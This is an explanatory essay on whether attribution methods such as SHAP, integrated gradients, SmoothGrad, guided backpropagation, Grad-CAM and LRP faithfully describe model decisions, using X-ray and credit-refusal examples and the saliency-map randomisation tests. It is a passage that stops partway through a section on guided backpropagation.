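# Whether saliency maps and SHAP values faithfully explain model decisions

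## What attributions claim about a decision, and what faithful means

Machine learning models help hospitals read scans and help lenders decide who gets credit. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so researchers have built methods that explain an output afterwards. Two of the most popular, saliency maps and SHAP values, give each part of the input a score for how much it supposedly mattered. These scores are easy to show to a doctor, a patient or a loan applicant, but researchers have disputed for years whether they describe the model accurately.

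Suppose a hospital's classifier labels a patient's chest X-ray "probable pneumonia", and the software shows the X-ray with a red patch over the lower right lung. A doctor will probably infer that something in that part of the lung led to the finding. If she can see a shadow there, she will trust the finding more. The patient may think the red patch is the disease.

Suppose a lender's model turns down a loan application, and the lender's letter lists four reasons: high use of available credit, a short credit history, a late payment and several recent credit inquiries. In the United States such a letter is called an adverse action notice, and the lender must by law state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Companies commonly score the features with SHAP or a similar method and list the top few, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024). The lender's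 staff will read the list as a record of what counted against the applicant. The applicant is more likely to read it as advice to pay down the cards, wait a year and apply again.

Some of these inferences may be right. None of them follows from the scores alone.

### The basic terms

A feature is one part of a model's input, such as a pixel, a blood test result or an applicant's income. An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, meant to explain one model output.

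A saliency map is an attribution for an image, shown as a picture that highlights the pixels or regions with high scores. Many saliency maps score each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would change the model's output.

A SHAP value is the part of the difference between one output and a baseline, such as the model's average output, that the method attributes to one feature. It is calculated as the change in the output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

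Saliency maps and SHAP values are post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate procedure computes them after training and they play no part in how the model reaches its output. A short decision tree needs no such procedure, because a reader can follow its branches to the result.

Explanations can also be global, describing how a model works overall, or local, identifying the inputs behind one particular output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, notes that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while customers mostly want local ones. The difference matters for a refusal letter, because income might rank first among a credit model's features across all applicants and still have nothing to do with one well-paid applicant's refusal. Saliency maps and SHAP values are local, although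 analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to get a global ranking.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms already using AI applied some explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of features, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. These are shares of firms, not decisions, so a firm that tries SHAP on a single fraud model counts the same as one that relies on it for every refusal letter. The survey also found that 46% of firms using or planning to use AI had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. AI adoption rose from 75% of firms in 2024 to 86% in the fourth survey, published in October 2026, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous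 AI trading despite 86% adoption*.

### What the model used, what would change its output, and what causes the outcome

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote wording that insurance supervisors have suggested for explaining a price to a customer: "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)". A customer could read this in at least three ways. It could mean that the model used driving history in setting this premium, that a better driving history would have brought a lower premium, or that drivers with this kind of history have more accidents because of it. An attribution alone does not show which of these claims it supports, and one can be true where another is false.

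A toy model from Cheon and colleagues shows the difference between what a model used and what would change its output. The model has two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant is under 60 and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings, and it approves only applicants who meet both conditions. Consider a 65-year-old applicant with little savings. With an approved applicant as the baseline, Shapley values attribute half the refusal to age and half to savings. This is a defensible account of what the model used, since either feature is enough for a refusal. But no action open to this applicant leads to a loan, because the model would still refuse them if they saved the 60,000, and they cannot become younger.

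The same thing happens with realistic data. Cheon and colleagues trained a credit model on a public lending dataset and examined one refused applicant. The four features with the largest SHAP scores included age, which the applicant could not change, and credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), which the applicant could change without affecting the decision. None of the four could lead to approval, but two other features could, monthly income and whether the applicant held multiple credit lines. Cheon and colleagues accept that an attribution can reflect the genuine principal reasons for a prediction, but object that it can still leave applicants with "reasons without recourse".

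An attribution can also leave out what an applicant most needs to check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but either one without the other adds nothing. A past delinquency alone adds 3 points, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule divides the joint 4 points equally, so credit history and utilisation score 2 each, delinquency scores 3 and inquiries score 2.5.

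| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if the applicant fixes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either named factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve this problem, as Shanklin and colleagues also note. If a model imposes a penalty whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place. Both factors would therefore score zero, even though they are the reason for the penalty.

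Some explanations specify what would change the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a customer that a mortgage "would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", and they suggest that laypeople may find this more useful than a technical account. Such a statement is a different claim from an attribution and needs its own evidence.

An attribution can correctly show what a model used without showing what causes the outcome in the world. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest. A classifier could learn to spot drains, because the patients with drains in its training images mostly have the label "collapsed lung". A saliency map that highlighted the drain would then correctly show what the model used, and painting the drain out of the image might well reverse the output. But the drain did not cause the collapse, and a model that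 relies on drains will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The drain is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold in use. Similarly, someone who stops applying for new credit cards will reduce the number of inquiries on file, and perhaps a credit model's estimate of risk, without becoming any more likely to repay.

A doctor who looks at a heat map to learn about a patient and an applicant who looks at a list of reasons to learn how to get a loan both need the attribution to be faithful, but that alone is not enough. A faithful attribution is accurate about the model's decision, which may not tell the doctor what is wrong with the patient or the applicant what to change.

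### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and much later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Shanklin and colleagues describe faithfulness in terms of the model's behaviour on a particular input. The word "behaviour" is general and doesn't fully specify what the explanation has to match, which matters when measuring faithfulness.

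The X-ray classifier shows how an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. Suppose one ward's X-rays carry a small metal marker in the corner, patients on this ward have pneumonia more often than others, and the classifier has learned to rely on the marker. A saliency map that highlights the lower lung would look medically sensible but misrepresent the classifier's decision. A map that highlights the marker would be accurate, even though it would look like a software malfunction to a radiologist. Only this second map would show the hospital that its model relies on the marker.

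It is tempting to think that an explanation must be faithful if people make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show why this does not follow. It highlights words in a text that a model has classified. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon find that sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, and their own performance improves. The highlights are useful, then, and they contain no truth at all about which words the model relied on. (How such a system could know when the model is wrong is beside the point; any correlation between good-looking explanations and correct outputs would have a similar effect.)

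Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A panel of radiologists' approval of a heat map therefore measures only its plausibility. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline of the diseased area has the same weakness, because a model can base its output on the wrong part of the image, and a faithful map should then highlight that part instead of the outlined area.

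The format of these explanations also limits how faithful they can be. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing it, the assumption behind every heat map that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. This assumption fails in the four-factor credit example, where a short history and high utilisation matter only in combination, which a single number beside each cannot convey. Any such list loses information about a model with interactions, so one can nearly always find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it unproductive to keep proving by counterexample that methods are unfaithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This seems right, but it means that anyone who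 uses a method, such as a hospital using saliency maps, needs evidence about their own model and cannot rely on the method's general reputation.

### Giving a reason and following up a hint

How faithful an explanation must be depends on what people do after reading it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge acts on a plausible but unfaithful explanation, believing it describes the model's reasoning. A clinician who uses an explanation to decide whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence is in a similar position, and Shanklin and colleagues say faithfulness is required in that case.

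Lenders' notices need to be faithful partly because of their purpose. US legislators wanted them to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors who have to explain themselves will discriminate less, and also to help applicants improve their applications or correct mistakes. An unfaithful notice defeats the first purpose because the lender could give an innocuous reason when a protected characteristic had in fact decided the case. An outsider also cannot assume that a change in the explanations reflects a change in how the model treats people. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a penalty against stereotyping to the training of a model that classifies human rights cases. In all five training runs, the words with the highest SHAP scores became worse at reproducing the model's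 output by themselves. The disparities between demographic groups did not shrink, and the model's performance stayed the same.

A developer looking for bugs can usually work with a less faithful explanation. If a saliency map highlights the metal marker, the developer can cover the marker on a thousand X-rays and see whether the outputs change. The map only has to suggest the experiment, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. Patients and loan applicants can't run the experiment because they have no access to the model, so the explanation is their only evidence.

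But that tolerance has a limit. Shanklin and colleagues count debugging among the uses that require faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and lead developers to fix the wrong thing. The danger is greatest when the map looks fine. Developers have a reason to run a test when the map highlights a marker, but not when it highlights the lung. A developer who is reassured by the lung map is using it to justify the model's decision rather than to debug the model.

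## How gradient-based saliency maps are computed

Several calculations could produce the red patch on the pneumonia X-ray, and nearly all of them use the gradient. Two of them may highlight different parts of the same image for the same output, so it matters which one a hospital's software runs.

### The gradient and a two-unit network

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel and calculates a score for each class, such as "pneumonia". Suppose brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.02. The ratio of the change in score to the change in brightness is 2. For a small enough change, this ratio is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. A negative derivative means that brightening the pixel lowers the score. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per pixel.

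Backpropagation, the algorithm developers also use to train networks, computes the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel in one backward pass, so nobody has to change the pixels one at a time. A neural network calculates its output in layers of simple units. Backpropagation works back through these layers from the output, multiplies the derivatives along each path, and adds the products for all paths that end at the same pixel.

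A tiny network is enough to follow the arithmetic. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can stand for two pixels, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), S = 2h₁ − 3h₂

When both inputs are 1, both hidden units equal 1 and the score S is −1. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones. Both units are active here, so the gradient of S equals the weights, (2, −3).

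Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a saliency map. They started from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map gives each pixel the size of its derivative and drops the sign:

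Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and has moved the output from 0 to 1. An X-ray classifier's score could level off in the same way. If a large shadow has already pushed the score to its maximum, fading the shadow slightly would not change the score, even though removing it would change the diagnosis.

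### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, because feature i adds wᵢxᵢ to the score. It does not help with the flat function above, where the product is 2 × 0 = 0.

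Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with such flat regions. The method needs a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of any signal, which for images is usually all black. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values:

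IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope, one half, by the difference between the input and the baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, integrated gradients add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the right total, and they recommend checking the total each time.

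For a linear model S = w·x, the gradient is w at every point on the path, so its average is also w and

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the best-known critique of saliency maps, gives half this amount. The extra factor of one half is a mistake in the derivation, which has wα inside the integral where it should have w, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is one half. The halved scores violate completeness because they account for only half of the change in the output. The mistake does not affect the paper's experiments, and halving every score would not change a rescaled map anyway.

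The choice of baseline has larger effects. In the two-unit network, a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of (2, −3). A baseline of (2, 2) gives (−2, 3), because both inputs are below their baseline values. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of zero, because x₁ equals its baseline value.

For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in methods that multiply by the input. If zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a map with a black baseline could understate the importance of the pocket of air around a collapsed lung. Researchers have tried other baselines, including a blurred copy of the image and the average training image. They have also averaged the scores obtained by using many training images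 as baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the average image can be untypical. The average image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is uniform grey.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no human could tell apart, and they showed this happening for one pixel. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the image, computes a map M for each copy and averages the maps:

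SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise

Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range gave the clearest maps, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckles might also be accurate, since the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and whether maps for two objects in the same image differed. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, these checks are mostly evidence of plausibility.

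The result also depends on whether the software drops the signs before or after averaging. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Taking absolute values first gives an average that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1.

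### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity*, a 2014 paper on network design, introduced guided backpropagation to get sharper pictures of what activates a unit. It changes one step of the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any ReLU that was inactive when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also blocks any signal that is negative when it reaches a ReLU. If g is the signal arriving from above and a is the unit's activation, the signal that continues downwards is

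g if g > 0 and a > 0, and otherwise 0

In the two-unit network, h₁ receives a signal of 2 and passes it on. The rule blocks the −3 that reaches h₂, so the guided map is (2, 0). Changing the weight −3 to −10 lowers the score from −1 to −8 and changes the gradient to (2, −10), but the guided map is still (2, 0). Changing the weight 2 to 5 changes the guided map to (5, 0), but software that divides each map by its largest value would draw both (2, 0) and (5, 0) as (1, 0).

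The result is no longer a derivative of anything the network computes, and *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) itself calls it an "imputed version" of the gradient. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, for a variant of the method, that a pixel can get a positive score only if some route from it to the output has only active units and positive derivatives. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say the method has a clear drawback because it cannot identify negative influence. This is a serious limitation for a doctor who wants to know whether anything in the scan counted against the diagnosis.

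### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every position in them. It averages these derivatives over the Z positions of each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

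αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The last step is meant to show only what raises the score. The result is coarse. For the networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016), it is a 14 × 14 grid, which the software stretches to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth outline a radiologist sees comes from this stretching and does not trace the edge of any structure in the image.

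Averaging the derivatives also loses information about location. The two hidden units in the tiny network apply the same function to different pixels, so they can serve as one feature map with two positions, A = (1, 1). The derivatives 2 and −3 average to −0.5, so both positions get −0.5, and the final ReLU leaves a blank map. If the output were 2h₁ − h₂, the average would be 0.5 and the map would highlight both pixels equally, although x₂ lowers the score. A real network has hundreds of feature maps, and averaging can cause the same errors within each one. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging for this reason.

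Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map G:

GGCᵢ = Lᵢ × Gᵢ

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to combine fine detail with dependence on the class, since guided backpropagation alone produces nearly identical maps for different classes. In an experiment in *Grad-CAM*, 43 online workers saw maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each map showed. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. But the product is zero wherever either map is zero, so Guided Grad-CAM cannot show any influence that guided backpropagation blocks.

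### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing up the output score itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the score at the output and splits it among the units below, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Ideally the total stays the same at every layer. In the basic rule, unit i receives a share of unit j's relevance in proportion to what it fed into j:

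Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ

In the two-unit network, h₁ contributes 2 to the output and h₂ contributes −3, for a total of −1. The relevance of h₁ is (2 / −1) × −1 = 2, and that of h₂ is (−3 / −1) × −1 = −3. Each unit then passes its relevance to its single input.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that gradient times input gives the same scores for any network built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, as long as the denominators include the bias terms (the constants that units add to their inputs). Each unit's activation then appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the input value times a product of weights, and that product is the gradient.

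Implementations often depart from the basic rule, because the shares become enormous when a denominator is close to zero. The ε-rule adds a small constant to move the denominator away from zero, which absorbs some of the relevance. The αβ-rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions to unit j. With α and β both one half, the output of the tiny network passes −0.5 to each hidden unit, whereas the basic rule passed 2 and −3. Bach and colleagues state that LRP is a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, so "we used LRP" does not specify which calculation was used.

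Bias terms also explain an apparent disagreement about LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, while Sarpong and Commey's survey lists the standard rules as free of this problem. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the first network subtracts 1 after applying a ReLU to x₁, and the second subtracts it before. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1). If the denominators leave out the bias, x₁ scores 1.5 in the first network and 2 in the second. If they include it, x₁ scores 3 in both.

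### The methods side by side

The table gives the scores for (x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1) for three versions of the tiny network. Integrated gradients use a baseline of (0, 0), and the SmoothGrad noise is small enough to keep both inputs positive.

| Method | S = 2h₁ − h₂ | S = 2h₁ − 3h₂ | S = 2h₁ − 10h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with signs | (2, −1) | (2, −3) | (2, −10) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (2, −3) | (2, −10) |
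| Integrated gradients | (2, −1) | (2, −3) | (2, −10) |
| SmoothGrad, with signs | (2, −1) | (2, −3) | (2, −10) |
| LRP, basic rule | (2, −1) | (2, −3) | (2, −10) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Five methods agree in this example only because both inputs equal 1 and no ReLU switches on or off nearby. At (1, 0.5), the plain gradient would stay the same, but gradient times input would halve the score of x₂.

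### From scores to a picture

Software has to turn the scores into colours, and each choice it makes can change what a reader concludes.

The most important choice is whether to keep the gradients' signs. Without them, (2, −3) becomes (2, 3), and x₂ looks like the strongest reason for a score that it lowers. A network with weights −2 and 3 would have the opposite output but the same absolute map. However, Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sign may reflect only contrast, since a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background produces positive ones. They found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, but signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. The choice also affects how similar two maps look in the randomisation tests.

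Most software also rescales each map, often by dividing it by its largest absolute value. Scores of (2, −3) and (0.02, −0.03) then give identical pictures, and every map has a brightest spot, even if no pixel had much effect. Rescaling also hides the sum of the scores, so a reader can't check completeness. A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile.

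Colours have no fixed meaning either. In a retinal scan that Sundararajan and colleagues explained with integrated gradients, green marks evidence for the network's grade of diabetic eye disease and red marks evidence against it. The lesions are red inside and green at the edges. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a 2020 paper that applied LRP to tissue slides, uses red for evidence for the class and blue for evidence against it. A doctor used to the tissue maps would misread the red inside the retinal lesions as evidence for the grade.

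### Medical images and vision transformers

Across these two papers, medical researchers used both integrated gradients and LRP. The tissue study applied LRP's ε-rule to the final classification layer and its αβ-rule to the convolutional layers, so a single map can depend on several settings.

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. In each layer, attention weights set how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad still work on these models because they need only derivatives. Sarpong and Commey, who searched the literature up to April 2025, name two other methods as standard for transformers. One, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which represents the information a patch keeps, and multiplies the results across layers:

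rollout = Πₗ (Aₗ + I)/2

This formula doesn't use a class score, so rollout gives the same map for "pneumonia" and "no finding". The other method, transformer relevance propagation, extends LRP to attention layers and starts from the score of a chosen class, so its maps can differ between diagnoses.

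## The randomisation tests and which methods failed them

A radiologist looking at a saliency map cannot tell how much of it comes from the trained model and how much from the X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to find out. Each test changes what the model has learned, computes a new map for the same image and compares it with the original map.

### The reasoning behind the tests

In the model randomisation test, a researcher replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanations change. Any explanation method ignores some changes to the model or the data, which does no harm unless the reader's task depends on what changed. Suppose a developer uses saliency maps to find out why a pneumonia classifier makes mistakes. The mistakes come from the trained weights. If the maps look the same with random weights, they cannot reveal the cause of the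 mistakes, because a classifier that had learned nothing would produce the same maps.

The label randomisation test applies the same reasoning to the training data. Adebayo and colleagues imagine assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and training a model on the result. If the explanation for a scan stays the same, it explained nothing about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

A map that does change could still be inaccurate, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

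### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the model randomisation test on Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They also ran it on small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes.

Their main procedure, cascading randomisation, starts at the output and works down towards the pixels, randomising one more block of layers at each step until no trained weights remain. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3. The first step makes the class scores meaningless, so a map that depends on the model's decision should change early, even though the lower layers can still detect the edges and textures they learned. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the extremes cut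 off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps from before and after randomisation with four measures of similarity, and some methods pass on one measure and fail on another. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The paper calculates it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. Suppose three pixels score (3, −2, 1) before randomisation and (−3, 2, −1) afterwards. The signed correlation is −1 and the absolute correlation is 1. If randomisation instead flips each sign with a probability of one half, the signed correlation over many pixels will be close to 0, and the absolute correlation will still be 1.

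The other two measures are closer to what a person sees. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small windows of the two maps. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) record the directions of the edges in each part of a map, so two maps with the same outlines score highly. As a check, the researchers compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. High similarity between two maps is therefore unlikely to be produced by the measure itself.

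Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomised, but whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, the method that failed most clearly. This is probably because a Grad-CAM map is a coarse grid stretched to the size of the image, so most of the small windows SSIM compares are nearly uniform whatever the weights are.

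Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG reflected this resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. So the pixels with large scores stayed roughly the same, but the information about whether each pixel counted for or against the class was lost. A doctor who sees these maps without signs could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

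Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did worst. Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that maps from both methods showed "no change regardless of model degradation" on every network and dataset. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, they described the guided backpropagation maps from trained and random weights as "virtually indistinguishable".

Part of this result came from a bug. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that the code had kept the maps of both methods identical even when the randomisation reached the layers nearest the image. Adebayo and colleagues then published a correction. Guided backpropagation still ignores the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers does distort its maps. Even with every weight random, the map looks very much like the input image. The main finding still holds, since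 the higher layers turn visual features into a decision, but the bone X-ray comparison probably overstates it.

Guided Grad-CAM's failure is less certain. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same, pixel for pixel, as the guided backpropagation maps beside them. The two should not match, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map, which was zero in one corner of the image. Grad-CAM did change in the test, so the coarse pattern of a correctly computed product should change too. The correction covers only guided backpropagation.

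### Training on shuffled labels

For the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the training images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They then computed saliency maps for the same test images from these networks and from networks trained on the true labels.

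Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more separate patches. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed mostly in sign, and the shape of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing about digits in general.

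This test covered only small greyscale images with black backgrounds. Gradient times input always gives black pixels a score of zero, so the outline of a white digit on black is bound to survive randomisation. The test on Inception v3 is better evidence about photographs and scans.

### Why the image shows through

Multiplying by the input is enough to explain the mixed result. Suppose three pixels have brightness (10, 1, 0), and two unrelated networks have gradients (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) and (−0.6, 0.4, −0.9). The products are (5, −0.8, 0) and (−6, 0.4, 0). The brightest pixel has the largest absolute score in both maps and the black pixel has a score of zero, because both products use the same brightness values. The signs come from the gradients, which are unrelated. Across a whole image, the absolute scores will therefore be correlated, but the signed scores will not.

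Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation without a network. They multiplied an image by two random vectors in place of gradients, compared the products, and found that the image dominated. One reviewer had doubted that this would hold outside MNIST, where most of each image is black, but the published experiment used ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient looks like noise, as it often does.

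Even a plain gradient can trace the image, because a convolutional network is sensitive to edges before any training. An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), conjectured that the lower layers dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly shapes what those layers represent. The full paper works this out for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, followed by ReLUs whose outputs the network adds up. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is

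∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The derivative thus depends on the image only through which of the nine nearby units are active.

A single row of pixels shows why this picks out edges. Suppose the row has brightness 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 and continues at the same levels on both sides. At each pixel, an untrained filter adds the brightness of that pixel and its left neighbour and subtracts three times the brightness of its right neighbour. The result is negative where the brightness is constant, so only the two units beside the step from 5 to 1 are active. Adding up their weights at each pixel gives derivatives of (0, 1, 2, −2, −3, 0). The map is blank in the flat areas and marks the edge, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues say only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.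 One reviewer objected that a one-layer convolutional network is a kind of edge detector, so edges in its map might be an accurate explanation.

They also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. For photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least under randomisation. An edge detector applied to a chest X-ray would outline the ribs, the heart and perhaps the border of a shadow in the lung. A doctor who already suspected pneumonia could easily mistake the outlined shadow for the classifier's reason.

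### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

A few months before the full paper appeared, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed mathematically why guided backpropagation reproduces the image. It analysed a network with one layer of random filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer of random output weights.

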